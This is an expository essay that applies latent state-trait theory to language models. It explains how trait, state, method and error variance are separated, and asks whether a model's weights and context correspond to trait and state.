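# Latent state-trait theory and language models: are the weights the trait and the context the state?

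## What would it mean for a language model to have traits and states?

Latent state-trait theory, a branch of psychological measurement, divides the differences among test scores into a part that stays with the person, a part that belongs to the occasion of testing, a part due to the way of measuring, and error. Psychologists use it to estimate, for instance, how much of an anxiety score reflects an anxious person and how much reflects a bad day. Researchers who give personality tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a similar problem, because one model can score differently from one conversation to the next. An obvious proposal is to treat what a model learned in training as its trait and the text it is currently responding to as its state.

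Suppose a researcher gives a chatbot a warmth questionnaire with ratings from 1 to 5. Its average score is 4 in a fresh conversation, 3 after a user has insulted it for several turns, and 2 when the researcher first instructs it to act as a stern judge. The program is the same in all three tests. It is not obvious which of the three scores, if any, represents the model's warmth.

The numbers are invented, but *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023) describes a real experiment of this kind. The researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 write about something that made them anxious. They then put these texts before items from an anxiety questionnaire, such as "I feel agonized over my problems", and gave the combined prompts to a range of models. For comparison, they also used neutral texts about a fact and prompts with no added text. The anxious texts shifted the models' scores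 predictably.

### What goes into an answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The computation depends on the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A large model has billions of them. Users of the same version of a chatbot share the same weights, which don't change between conversations unless the developer retrains or replaces the model.

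The context is all the text the model receives when it answers. It includes the question, the conversation so far, and usually a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the company or researcher running the model places before the user's first message. A persona prompt is an instruction in the context to act as a particular character or person, like the stern judge above. *Dynamic Personality Adaptation in Large Language Models via State Machines* (2026) describes a system prompt with two parts. The first is a fixed role description, with details such as a simulated patient's name and age. The second changes during the conversation, and for a submissive patient it includes the line "You are rather cautious and prefer to leave decisions to the other person."

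Some products also keep a memory, which is text saved from earlier conversations and inserted into later ones. The context of a new conversation can therefore contain text even though its history is empty. In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) treat the "personality" of a deployed system as something that can emerge from the base model, the system instructions, the memory and the conversation together.

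Besides the weights and the context, a response depends on a random draw, so the same input can give different responses on different calls, as Harry and Feng (2026) point out in *Personas Are Not People*. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most probable token, and at a higher one it picks less probable tokens more often. In what follows, a run is one answer or set of answers generated from a given context. If two runs from an identical context give warmth scores of 4.1 and 3.9, neither the weights nor the context can explain the difference.

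### How a model takes a personality test

Most of the questionnaires come from human psychology. A common one is the Big Five Inventory, which *Humanizing LLMs* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) includes in its survey of psychological tests for language models. The inventory has 44 short statements covering openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The respondent rates each statement from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and the score on each dimension is the average of its ratings. Many questionnaires also contain reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less of the trait. On a warmth scale, a 5 for "I am cold toward others" would count as a 1. If about half the items on a scale are reverse-keyed, a respondent who agrees with everything scores near the middle rather than at the top.

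Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*. They gave nine models seven questionnaires, 157 items in all, in Chinese and English, and repeated the whole battery five times. They set out the rules in a system message and sent each item, with its response options, as a separate request. Unlike a person taking the test, the model therefore had no memory of the other items. They left the sampling settings at each provider's defaults. Since the five repeats used the same prompts, differences between them come mainly from random sampling.

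In an earlier study, *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) took the opposite approach and deliberately varied the context when testing 18 models. Each prompt contained a short biography with details like "I like to remodel homes", an instruction to answer in a way that matched it, and an item such as "I value cooperation over competition" with a rating scale. By combining different biographies, item instructions and wordings of the scale, they obtained 1,250 sets of answers per model. They ranked the possible ratings by the probability the model gave to each, rather than having it write an answer. The spread in their scores therefore comes from the prompts and hardly at all from chance, so it measures a different kind of variation from the spread reported in the later study.

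Consistent scores may still not measure personality. Serapio-García and colleagues distinguish a test's reliability, the consistency of its measurements, from its validity, which is whether it measures what it is supposed to. A model may consistently rate itself as agreeable and still not behave agreeably in other tasks. Shao and colleagues warn against reading the scores as human traits, since the items were written for someone with a body, a life story and feelings. Even after up to five attempts per item, the models gave no valid answer to 13% of items, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave none to 38%. Items about extraversion and emotional stability were among those that most often lacked a valid answer.

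Studies of this kind usually express their results as shares of variance, which is the average squared distance of scores from their mean. Suppose a second chatbot scores 5, 4 and 3 in the three situations where the first scored 4, 3 and 2. The variance of all six scores is about 0.92. The two models' averages are 4 and 3, and the variance of those averages is 0.25. The remaining 0.67 comes from the spread of each model's scores around its own average. So 27% of the variance lies between the models and 73% within them.

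Suppose the second chatbot had instead scored 3, 4 and 5, so it was coldest in the fresh conversation and warmest as a stern judge. These figures would all be the same, even though the two models would react to the situations in opposite ways. And with only one run per situation, we can't tell how much of the 73% was due to chance.

### How psychologists came to separate traits from states

The distinction has a practical origin. Zuckerman (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls that in 1958 the director of a psychiatric research institute in Indiana asked for a test that could measure changes in anxiety during hypnosis, in pregnancy or under new tranquillisers. The standard tests were unsuitable because their questions were about how people "often" or "usually" felt. Zuckerman devised a list of adjectives that could be used with either of two instructions, "how do you generally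 feel" or "how do you feel now". Students' scores on the "now" version rose just before examinations and dropped on ordinary class days.

Charles Spielberger and two colleagues later built the best-known test of this type, the State-Trait Anxiety Inventory, which has two separate 20-item scales. On the state scale, people rate how strongly they feel something at the moment, from "not at all" to "very much so". On the trait scale, they rate how often they generally feel it, from "almost never" to "almost always". Slides on the Personality Project website use these instructions to illustrate the usual distinction between what a person normally feels, thinks or does and what they are feeling, thinking or doing right now. The wording alone does not guarantee a trait measurement, because a model that receives the trait scale after a hostile exchange still has that exchange in its context.

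Meanwhile, psychologists were also debating whether traits explain behaviour at all. In 1968 Walter Mischel reviewed studies that compared people's behaviour in different situations and found correlations no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. (A correlation of 1 would mean that people keep exactly the same relative positions from one situation to another, and 0 that their positions in one give no guide to their positions in the other.) The most talkative guest at a party is unlikely to be the most talkative student in a seminar. The "situation" side concluded that psychologists should study how people react to circumstances instead of labelling people, while the "person" side held that people act much the same most of the time, apart from reasonable adjustments. Interactionism, a compromise, located personality in how people differ in their responses to a given situation. *Construal and Contact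 in Person–Situation Relations* credits the debate with prompting later theories that made situations central to personality.

William Fleeson, a psychologist at Wake Forest University, argued that both sides were right. In *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, he explains that the way to test this is to follow people through their daily lives. Participants might carry a handheld device for a few weeks and, several times a day, rate from 1 to 7 how extraverted or agreeable they are being. This gives a distribution of scores for each person. The typical person's behaviour varied more between occasions than average behaviour varied between people, which supports the situation side. But when Fleeson compared each person's average rating for one week with their average for another, the correlations were typically around 0.9. Averaging removes much of the hour-to-hour variation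 and leaves the level around which a person's behaviour varies.

On this account a trait is a distribution of states, so an extravert still has quiet hours. People differ mainly in where their distributions are centred. Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme later developed the idea into Whole Trait Theory, which also explains the momentary states as products of goals, beliefs and interpretations of the situation.

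### The proposed mapping

Traits, situations and measurement error all have apparent counterparts in language models. A model's weights persist from one conversation to the next and differ between models, as traits persist in people and differ between them. The context is temporary and differs between conversations, as situations do. Apart from settings such as temperature, an answer depends only on the weights, the context and a random draw, and the random draw closely resembles measurement error.

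In some ways, traits and states are easier to study in models than in people. A researcher can give ten models exactly the same insults, repeat one prompt a hundred times, or delete a context and start again. A person can't be reset this way, because anyone retaking a test has already taken it once. The main practical complication is that providers update their models. Shao and colleagues ran two versions of their prompts, in April and June 2026, and caution that changes in the deployed models may account for part of the difference between the two sets of scores.

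If the mapping is right, results for models should resemble Fleeson's results for people. A model's average score over many conversations should be nearly the same when measured again, and different models should have different averages. A hostile exchange should shift the score by more than it varies across repeated runs from the same context; otherwise the supposed state is noise. The shift should also disappear in the next fresh conversation, unless stored memory carries the exchange over.

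Several findings would count against the mapping. Models might rank differently in different contexts, so that the warmer of two models in a fresh conversation becomes the colder one after an insult. We could then infer little about warmth in general from knowing which weights produced an answer, though we might infer a lot about how that model reacts to insults. Interactionists thought of people in much the same way. A steady score might also come from a system prompt that never changes, in which case the context produces the stability that the mapping attributes to the weights. Harry and Feng draw on latent state-trait theory in this way. The "persons" in their analysis are simulated people, so the stable part of behaviour belongs to a written profile and not to a model. Or the score might be steady only because a model tends to choose high ratings. A more basic objection, which no experiment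 can remove, is that a trait in the theory's own sense is an expected score, and weights are not scores.

The answer may also differ from trait to trait. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compares each model's average scores in five framings, including a news item, a Reddit post and a video blog. Differences between models accounted for 46 to 69% of the variance in these averages for anger, disgust, surprise, agreeableness and conscientiousness, more than context did. Context accounted for more of the variance for fear, joy, sadness, openness and neuroticism, at 43 to 72%. It is unclear whether this division reflects anything psychological or only the calibration of the classifiers that produced the scores.

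## How does latent state-trait theory divide a score?

Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus random error. Latent state-trait theory builds on this and allows the true score to differ from one situation to another. Steyer, Ferring and Schmitt (1992) presented the theory in *States and traits in psychological assessment*, and Steyer, Schmitt and Eid (1999) returned to it in *Latent state-trait theory and research in personality and individual differences*. Steyer, Mayer and colleagues (2015) later changed its definitions in *A theory of states and traits*.

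### Definitions

Suppose a nurse spends 80% of working hours on quiet shifts and 20% in emergencies. If we could test the nurse's anxiety repeatedly in each situation, erasing the memory of earlier tests each time, the scores would average 30 on quiet shifts and 40 in emergencies. These averages are the nurse's latent states. "Latent" means that nobody can observe them directly. A real test yields one score, which may be a few points too high or too low because the nurse misread a question or ticked a box in a hurry.

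The nurse's latent trait is the average over both situations, weighted by how often the nurse is in each: 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 40 = 32. The state residual is the state minus the trait, so it is −2 on quiet shifts and +8 in emergencies.

To write this in general terms, let Y be an observed score and E an expected value, meaning the average over endless repetitions. The vertical bar reads "given". Leaving out the subscripts for item and time, these are the definitions used by Heo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of Latent State-Trait Theory Framework in Piecewise Growth Models*:

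Latent state: τ = E(Y | person, situation)

Latent trait: ξ = E(Y | person)

State residual: ζ = τ − ξ

Measurement error: ε = Y − τ

The score is therefore the sum of the trait, the state residual and the error, or Y = ξ + ζ + ε. If the nurse scores 37 in an emergency, the trait contributes 32 points, the state residual adds 8 and the error subtracts 3.

This equation is true by definition for any person and any test, so no data could refute it. It also implies nothing about what causes anxiety. The trait is an average of scores, so it depends partly on which situations a person meets. If the nurse moved to a ward where only 5% of the hours were emergencies, the latent trait would fall from 32 to 30.5, even though the nurse would react to quiet shifts and emergencies exactly as before.

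In the basic version of the theory, the state residual, ζ, combines two effects. Emergencies may make every nurse more anxious, which is a main effect of the situation. This nurse may also react to them more strongly than others do, which is an interaction between person and situation.

### From scores to shares of variance

Researchers mostly use the theory to study differences among people, so they work with variances. (So does generalizability theory, a related method that splits scores by person, item, occasion and so on.) A person's state residuals average zero, as the nurse's do: 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 8 = 0. Knowing someone's trait therefore doesn't help to predict the residual, and the same holds for the error. When parts of a score are unrelated in this way, their variances add up:

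Var(Y) = Var(ξ) + Var(ζ) + Var(ε)

Three coefficients follow, which Nacke and Mayer (2025) set out in *Level‐specific reliability coefficients from the perspective of latent state‐trait theory*:

Consistency = Var(ξ) / Var(Y)

Occasion specificity = Var(ζ) / Var(Y)

Reliability = [Var(ξ) + Var(ζ)] / Var(Y) = consistency + occasion specificity

A good trait questionnaire should have high consistency, but in a questionnaire about how people feel at the moment, high consistency would be a bad sign because it would mean the scores depend little on the occasion. *Developing, evaluating, and interpreting personality state measures* (Bader, Columbus and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes judging state questionnaires by their occasion specificity rather than by the standards for trait tests.

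A test can have low occasion specificity and still measure states well. Nacke and Mayer give the example of a long, precise intelligence test. People differ so much in intelligence that the trait accounts for nearly all the variance, which leaves little for the occasion. But the test also has very little error, so a change in someone's score may well be real. A separate coefficient, within-person reliability, captures this by leaving the trait out of the calculation: Var(ζ) / [Var(ζ) + Var(ε)].

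Many studies report an intraclass correlation (ICC) instead. It is the share of score variance that lies between people rather than within them:

ICC = Var(between) / [Var(between) + Var(within)]

The 27% we worked out earlier for two chatbots was a crude share of this kind. An ICC resembles a consistency coefficient, but with only one score per occasion, the variance within people contains both the state residual and the error. An ICC of 0.65 therefore leaves 0.35 for the two together, so we can't read that 0.35 as the effect of the situation. For this reason, *Temporal Stability of Vagally‐Mediated Heart Rate Variability Over a One‐Year Period*, a study of 175 people measured on two occasions, fitted a latent state-trait model instead of relying on an ICC or a retest correlation.

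Some papers also use the names "consistency" and "occasion specificity" for different fractions. *Using Multigroup-Multiphase Latent State-Trait Models* (Geiser, Griffin and Shiffman, 2016) divides by the true-score variance, which excludes error, so the two fractions always add up to 1, however noisy the test is.

### An example with two half-tests

Nobody can test a person endlessly in the same situation, so researchers estimate the variances from how scores covary across people. They usually split a questionnaire into two halves and give both halves on two occasions.

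Imagine that several hundred people take a 20-item anxiety questionnaire in March and again in May. Half A contains the odd-numbered items and half B the even-numbered ones, which gives four scores per person. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each score have a variance of 1 and let the trait and the state affect both halves equally (researchers call this equal loadings). Covariance measures how far two scores rise and fall together from person to person, and with variances of 1 it is the same as the correlation. Suppose the data look like this:

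| Scores compared | Covariance | What the scores have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Different halves, same occasion | 0.80 | Trait and state |
| Different halves, different occasions | 0.60 | Trait |
| Same half, different occasions | 0.65 | Trait and method |
| A score with itself (its variance) | 1.00 | Trait, state, method and error |

The scores on half A in March and half B in May come from different items and different days, so only the trait can explain their covariance of 0.60. The trait variance is therefore 0.60.

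On the same day, the two halves covary at 0.80, compared with 0.60 when one is taken in March and the other in May. The extra 0.20 comes from whatever affected people on that day, so it is the variance of the state residual. Half A in March and half A in May covary at 0.65, which is 0.05 more than different halves do across the two months. This 0.05 is a method effect, which arises because people responded to something particular to those ten items on both occasions. Trait, state and method variance add up to 0.85, which leaves 0.15 for error.

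The consistency of each half is then 0.60 and its occasion specificity is 0.20. The method effect is also systematic, so it counts toward reliability, which is 0.85. In *The stable component of maternal depressive symptoms predicts offspring emotional and behavioral symptoms*, Cerniglia, Dentale and colleagues (2020) also count this third share toward reliability and call it method specificity.

A longer test would reduce the error and method variances but not the trait and state variances. If we average the two halves, the errors partly cancel and their variance drops from 0.15 to 0.075. The method variance drops from 0.05 to 0.025. The trait and state variances stay at 0.60 and 0.20, because both halves reflect the same trait and were taken on the same day. Out of a new total of 0.90, the trait now accounts for 67% and the state for 22%. Adding questions can't remove the effect of a bad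 day, and it increases that effect's share of the variance.

The calculation assumes that what happened to people in March no longer affects them in May, that the errors are unrelated, and that the traits have not changed in between.

Researchers usually fit all the covariances at once with structural equation modelling, a statistical method that estimates unobserved variables from observed ones. This needs large samples, but with small ones they can work from the covariances directly. *Stability of individual differences in executive functions in kindergarten children* takes this approach with a game in which children had to hold back a response on some trials. The researchers scored trials 1–7 and 8–14 separately and estimated the trait variance as the mean of the covariances between the two occasions. They cite evidence that this approach gives nearly unbiased estimates with as few as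 ten people, but it doesn't separate the method effect from the trait. In the anxiety example, averaging all four covariances between March and May gives a trait variance of 0.625 and a state variance of 0.175, so the trait variance includes half of the method effect.

### Why one score per occasion isn't enough

Suppose that we had given only half A in March and May. We would know that its variance is 1 and that the two scores covary at 0.65. The 0.65 is the sum of trait and method, and the remaining 0.35 is the sum of state and error. Very different sets of values fit these two numbers:

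| | Trait | State | Method | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The values found with both halves | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Occasions have no effect | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| The test has no error | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0 |

Testing more people would make the 0.65 more precise, but it wouldn't help us choose between the rows. Giving both halves on a single day wouldn't be enough either, because we can't tell how much of their 0.80 covariance would remain in May. Separating trait, state and error therefore takes at least two scores on each of at least two occasions.

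Heo and colleagues simulated what happens when researchers ignore this. They generated scores for 100, 250 or 500 people on seven occasions, with two indicators (separate scores for the same thing) each time. Each indicator had a true reliability of 0.80. They analysed the data with one model that used both indicators and another that used only their average. They repeated the simulation 1,000 times for each condition.

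With both indicators, the estimated reliability was within 1% of the true value. The model with only the average did equally well when situations had no effect. When they had an effect, this model underestimated reliability, by about half at an occasion specificity of 0.40, and larger samples did not correct this. In the half-test example, that specificity means each indicator's variance is 0.40 trait, 0.40 state and 0.20 error. Averaging two indicators halves the error to 0.10, so 0.80 of the total variance of 0.90 is systematic, and the true reliability is 0.89. A model without a state component can only treat the state as error, so its estimate is 0.40 out of 0.90, or 0.44.

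### Method effects

A method effect is a systematic difference in scores that comes from how researchers measure a trait. It can arise from the wording of an item, from whether agreement indicates more or less of the trait, or from who does the rating. For years, a person's friends may rate her as calmer than she rates herself. This adds stable variance, which a researcher who used only one kind of rating would mistake for trait variance.

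A model that leaves out method effects can fit the data very badly. Nacke and Mayer reanalysed data from 114 working adults who rated themselves twice each weekday for two weeks on six adjectives about narcissistic admiration, such as "glorious" and "superior". They first assumed that all six items measured exactly the same trait. That model had a comparative fit index of 0, whereas a good model has one near 1. When they gave each item its own trait and let these traits correlate, the index rose to 0.986.

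About 70% of the stable variance in one adjective, "envied", was not shared with the other adjectives, compared with 22 to 44% for three of the others. Nacke and Mayer suspect that the wording explains the difference. The other adjectives are near-synonyms for feeling grand, and "envied" may be closer to rivalry, another aspect of narcissism.

There are several ways to separate the method from the trait. In the anxiety example, each half had its own method effect, and the trait was what the halves shared. Nacke and Mayer object to models with separate, uncorrelated method effects because nobody can define those effects as expected scores the way the theory requires. They favour choosing one item or half as a standard. The trait is then the trait as the standard measures it, and the other items or halves get a method factor for the stable variance that the standard can't predict.

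If half A is the standard, its trait variance in the example becomes 0.65 and it has no method effect. The stable part of half B also has a variance of 0.65. Half A predicts 0.60² / 0.65 = 0.55 of this, and the other 0.10 is method variance. Choosing half B as the standard would reverse these figures. The stable share of each half is 0.65 either way, but how much of it counts as "trait" depends on which half the researcher chooses. Papers also differ on whether an item's consistency coefficient includes stable method variance. Nacke and Mayer include it, while Tinhof and Mayer (2025), in *Making Multimethod Latent State–Trait Models for Random and Fixed Situations Accessible*, leave it out.

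Some method effects last only for a day. Tinhof and Mayer imagine that distressing news has put everyone in a bad mood on the first occasion. People might then agree more readily with "worries a lot", while their answers to "is relaxed, handles stress well" hardly change. The two kinds of item would give inconsistent results on that day but not on the next. To allow for this, their model has one set of method factors that stay the same across occasions and a separate set for each occasion.

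### Traits that change

Early versions of the theory treated a trait as fixed. The abstract of the 2015 revision lists four facts that a theory of measurement must account for: observations contain error, they always take place in some situation, they always use some method, and "there is no person without a past". The last fact led to the biggest change, which was to replace the person with the "person-at-time-t", meaning someone with all the experiences they have had up to that time.

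In the definitions above, "person" then means the person at the time of the test. A woman's latent trait may change after a divorce or a year of therapy. In the older version, her trait would have to stay the same, and the model would attribute any difference to the occasion.

Two occasions aren't enough to tell a changed trait from a passing state. The figures in the anxiety example would look the same if there were no states and people's traits had changed between March and May. A trait variance of 0.80 in each month, with a correlation of 0.75 between the months, also gives a covariance of 0.80 within an occasion and 0.60 across occasions. A third test in July would help. The covariance between different halves from March and July should again be 0.60 if people fluctuate around a fixed trait, but should fall to 0.80 × 0.75² = 0.45 if their traits keep drifting at the same rate.

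Researchers can also let the trait change within the model. Geiser, Griffin and Shiffman used data from 338 smokers in an earlier trial who were randomly assigned to nicotine replacement or a placebo before they quit. Their model gave each smoker one trait level for the weeks before quitting and another for the time after, with separate state residuals around each. Ratings of "calm" and "content" fluctuated less after quitting, by about the same amount in both groups, although the researchers had expected moods to fluctuate more, especially with the placebo. Heo and colleagues tested models that also let the trait rise or fall steadily, at one rate before a turning point and another after it.

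States can also outlast the occasion. A bad mood usually lasts at least a few hours, so someone who answers questions at noon and again at two o'clock may be in the same mood both times. If researchers assume that the two state residuals are unrelated, part of this mood will be counted as trait. They can instead add a carry-over effect, in which each state residual depends partly on the one before. According to *On the Definition of Latent-State-Trait Models With Autoregressive Effects*, the 2015 revision of the theory excludes one of the most widely used models of this kind, and how best to define carry-over is still an open question.

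### Random and fixed situations

In the anxiety example, nobody recorded what people were doing in March or May. One person may have come from a funeral and another from a holiday. Tinhof and Mayer call these random situations. They are enough to estimate how much of the variance is due to the occasion, but not to tell whether a situation affects everyone alike or only some people, because the state residual includes both effects.

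Situations in such studies may not be random either. *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* (2015) gives the example of the first session, when participants are still getting used to the procedure. That session often differs from later ones in the same way for everybody, which may be one reason some models find no occasion effect at certain sessions.

To separate the two effects, researchers need fixed situations, chosen in advance and the same for everyone. They test each person in every situation on at least two occasions. In the study that Tinhof and Mayer use as their example, 425 people answered questions about negative emotions on two occasions about 11 days apart. Each time, they filled in one version about their everyday life offline and another about their life online. Each version had six items, so each person had 24 scores over the two occasions.

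The model then gives each person one trait for each fixed situation. With T₁ as the offline trait and T₂ as the online trait,

T₂ = T₁ + (T₂ − T₁)

The term in brackets is the effect of being online. Its mean shows whether people score higher or lower online on average, and its variance shows how much the effect varies from person to person. If everyone scored exactly one point lower online, the mean would be −1 and the variance zero. People would keep the same order, and the two traits would correlate perfectly.

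An average effect of zero doesn't mean that the situation is unimportant. Suppose three people have offline traits of 2, 3 and 4 and online traits of 2.5, 3 and 3.5. The mean difference is zero, but the calmest person has become more emotional and the most emotional person calmer. To detect this, the model predicts the difference from the offline trait:

T₂ − T₁ = β₀ + β₁T₁ + ω

For these three people, β₀ is 1.5 and β₁ is −0.5, so each extra point offline goes with a change that is half a point lower. The last term, ω, stands for individual reactions that the offline trait doesn't predict, and is zero here. Tinhof and Mayer cite earlier research with a similar pattern, in which people with high offline scores often reported lower ones online and some people with low scores reported higher ones.

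Squaring the correlation between T₁ and T₂ gives the share of trait variance that the two situations have in common. If the correlation is 0.9, they share 81%, and 19% is specific to the situation. None of this 19% would appear as occasion specificity, because each person's online trait is as stable across occasions as their offline trait. So this model counts a stable difference between contexts as part of the trait, whereas the basic model with random situations would count it as part of the state. The extra detail requires more data, and Tinhof and Mayer say their full model, which also includes method effects, generally needs 300 to 500 people.

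### What researchers find in people

Published questionnaire studies give an idea of the usual proportions. Of these, *Exploring Occasion Specificity in the Assessment of DSM-5 Maladaptive Personality Traits* used the questionnaire closest to a full personality inventory. It measured 25 problematic traits in 611 people three times, two months apart. On average, the trait accounted for 79.5% of the variance and the situation for 7.7%.

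| Questionnaire | Time between tests | Trait | Occasion | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 maladaptive personality traits | 2 months | 79.5% | 7.7% | 12.8% |
| Narcissistic admiration (Nacke and Mayer) | Twice a day for two weeks | 81.1% | 13.8% | 5.1% |
| Mothers' depressive symptoms (Cerniglia and colleagues) | About 3 years | 94% | 2% | 4% |

The last row measures symptoms rather than personality, and its trait share is unusually high. Cerniglia and colleagues followed 160 mothers in Italy from when their children were two until they were eight, excluding mothers with a psychiatric diagnosis. They split the items to make the two halves as alike as possible. The method effect accounted for only 0.2% of the variance, and they dropped it from the model.

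The shares for narcissistic admiration are surprisingly close to those for the maladaptive traits, given that the instructions asked people how they felt "right now". Nacke and Mayer doubt that the scale measures a state at all. They note that ordinary trait questionnaires often have an occasion specificity of this size, and cite *Situational Effects in Trait Assessment* (Deinzer et al., 1995), which examined three such questionnaires. Asking about the present moment evidently doesn't guarantee that most of the differences in the answers will come from that moment.

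The changes that the scale detected were mostly real, with a within-person reliability of 0.73. Shorter scales can be less reliable. In *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, participants rated their momentary personality with two items for each of the Big Five dimensions, and within-person reliability in the laboratory data ranged from 0.41 for agreeableness to 0.71 for extraversion.

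*A comprehensive psychometrics of cognitive ability measures* splits the variance of 48 ability measures and finds an average of 46% for the trait, 18% for the particular task, 3% for the occasion and 32% for everything else. The occasion matters even less than in the personality questionnaires, and much less than the choice of task.

These figures describe differences within a group, so they don't measure how much any one person varies. They also depend on who is in the group. If the people in the anxiety example had been more alike, with a trait variance of 0.30 instead of 0.60, the consistency of each half would have been 0.43 instead of 0.60, even if everyone's answers had fluctuated just as much.

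## Do weights match the trait and context the state by definition?

They do not. In the theory's definitions, the weights correspond to the person and the context to the situation, whereas a trait and a state are both expected scores. If the nurse would be expected to score 40 for anxiety in an emergency, the emergency is the situation and the 40 is the state.

Under the theory's definitions, two models can be in different states after receiving the same text, so the context is not the state. A model's trait can also change without its developer retraining or replacing it, so the weights are not the trait.

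### A model's score as a function

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, write a language model as a function that turns a prompt into an output and depends on the model's weights. They also point out that a model keeps no internal record of earlier calls. Adding the random draw to their notation and converting the output into a score gives

Y = f(w, c, u)

Here w stands for the weights, c for the context and u for the random draw. The function f includes everything else that leads to the number, such as the temperature setting and the rule for scoring an answer. The definitions that Heo and colleagues use for people then become:

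| Term in the theory | For a language model |
|---|---|
| Person | w |
| Situation | c |
| Latent state | τ = E(Y given w and c), an average over random draws |
| Latent trait | ξ = E(Y given w), an average over random draws and contexts |
| State residual | ζ = τ − ξ |
| Measurement error | ε = Y − τ |

Suppose that after an insult, a model rates itself 3 on a warmth item with probability 0.2, 4 with probability 0.5 and 5 with probability 0.3. Its latent state is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1. If it answers 3, the error is −1.1. Anyone who can see the model's probabilities can calculate its latent state exactly, whereas psychologists can only estimate a person's.

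Temperature changes the state as well as the amount of noise. At a temperature near zero, this model would almost always answer 4. The error would nearly vanish, but the state would also move from 4.1 to 4, so a comparison of states has to keep the temperature constant.

Sampled words also become part of the context for what follows. If a model's first reply is irritable by chance, its second reply depends partly on that irritable text. A researcher would count the irritability as part of the situation if c means all the text before the second reply, but as error if c means only the opening prompt.

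*Supplemental Text to the Manuscript "A Multimethod Latent State-Trait Model"* defines separate sets of possible persons, possible situations and possible outcomes, which keeps persons and situations formally distinct from scores. A latent state therefore depends on both a person and a situation.

Language models have a similar internal dependence. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe an experiment in which Claude had to add a rhyming line to "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and a representation of "rabbit" was active before it began the line. They imagine another model taking over after "His hunger". It would receive the same words but process them with its own weights, and it might aim for a different rhyme, such as "habit".

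Someone could reply that these internal activations are the real state, in the everyday sense of a condition the model is in. Researchers can change them without changing the text. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B, a model with publicly available weights, had drifted into presenting itself as conscious. They edited the activations stored from its earlier replies and then asked it ten times who it was. The edited model called itself a "language model" every time, and the unedited one a "ghost in the machine".

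Outside such experiments, though, the activations follow from the weights and the context. When a provider moves a conversation to another server, the same model usually reprocesses the transcript, which recreates the activations almost exactly. An internal state of this kind therefore doesn't require another input to f. Models also don't seem good at keeping information that is in neither the weights nor the text. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) tested this with routines from magic tricks, in which a model had to keep a hidden number "in mind" and transform it step by step. The models lost track.

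### Two models in two contexts

Imagine two models, A and B, with these expected scores in two contexts:

| | State in context 1 | State in context 2 | Trait if both contexts are equally likely | Trait if context 2 makes up 90% of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7.8 |
| Model B | 2 | 8 | 5 | 7.4 |

If the two contexts are equally likely, model A's trait is 7, the average of its states 6 and 8, and model B's trait is 5, the average of its states 2 and 8. In context 1, the state residuals are 6 − 7 = −1 for model A and 2 − 5 = −3 for model B, so the same text produces different states and different residuals in the two models. In context 2, both models have a state of 8 even though their weights differ.

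Now suppose a company builds a popular product that always gives the models context 2, and this context comes to make up 90% of their use. Model A's trait rises to 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.8 and model B's to 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.4, so the difference between them shrinks from 2 points to 0.4. The weights have not changed, and each model responds to each context as before.

The models' ranking can change too. A model C that scores 7 in context 1 and 4 in context 2 has a trait of 5.5 when the contexts are equally likely, which puts it above model B. When context 2 makes up 90% of use, model C's trait is 4.3, below model B's 7.4. We can't say which model is warmer in general without specifying how often each context occurs.

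The nurse's trait also depended on a mix of situations, but the nurse's job supplied that mix. For a language model, the mix could be, for example, the conversations in one product, all the model's conversations, or a researcher's list of prompts. A test with 50 hostile prompts and 50 neutral ones estimates the trait for a world in which half of all conversations are hostile. I would be wary of calling this the model's trait without qualification.

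The mix can also differ between models, because programmers may prefer one model and people looking for company may prefer another. Two models that respond identically to every context could then have different traits. If both respond as model A does, but only one has the 90% mix, their traits are 7 and 7.8.

To see how much of a state residual is particular to one model, we can use a formula from Lakey (2016), in *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*:

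Interaction = score − person's mean − situation's mean + overall mean

The models' overall mean score is 6, and their mean in context 1 is 4. Model A averages 7 across contexts and scores 6 in context 1, while model B averages 5 and scores 2. Context 1 therefore lowers scores by 2 points on average, but it lowers model A's by 1 and model B's by 3. The interaction is the difference between each model's change and the average change, which is 6 − 7 − 4 + 6 = 1 for model A and 2 − 5 − 4 + 6 = −1 for model B.

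### One set of responses, different trait shares

The two models' averages, 7 and 5, have a variance of 1. The two contexts' averages, 4 and 8, have a variance of 4, and the interactions, which are all 1 or −1, have a variance of 1. These variances add up to 6, the variance of the four states. We can now imagine many models and contexts with the same three variances and no measurement error.

If each model is given its own random contexts, one may answer after an insult and another after a compliment. All three sources then contribute to the differences between models, so the total variance is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. Only the model variance of 1 carries over to the next occasion, when every model has a new context, so the trait share is 1/6, or 17%.

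If instead all the models receive the same context on each occasion, an insult lowers their average score but doesn't add to the differences between them. The variance across models is then 1 + 1 = 2, and the trait share is 1/2.

Both figures are correct. The 1/6 applies if we see a score from an unknown conversation and want to know how much it reflects the model. The 1/2 applies if we compare models on the same prompt and want to know how much of the difference would remain on another prompt.

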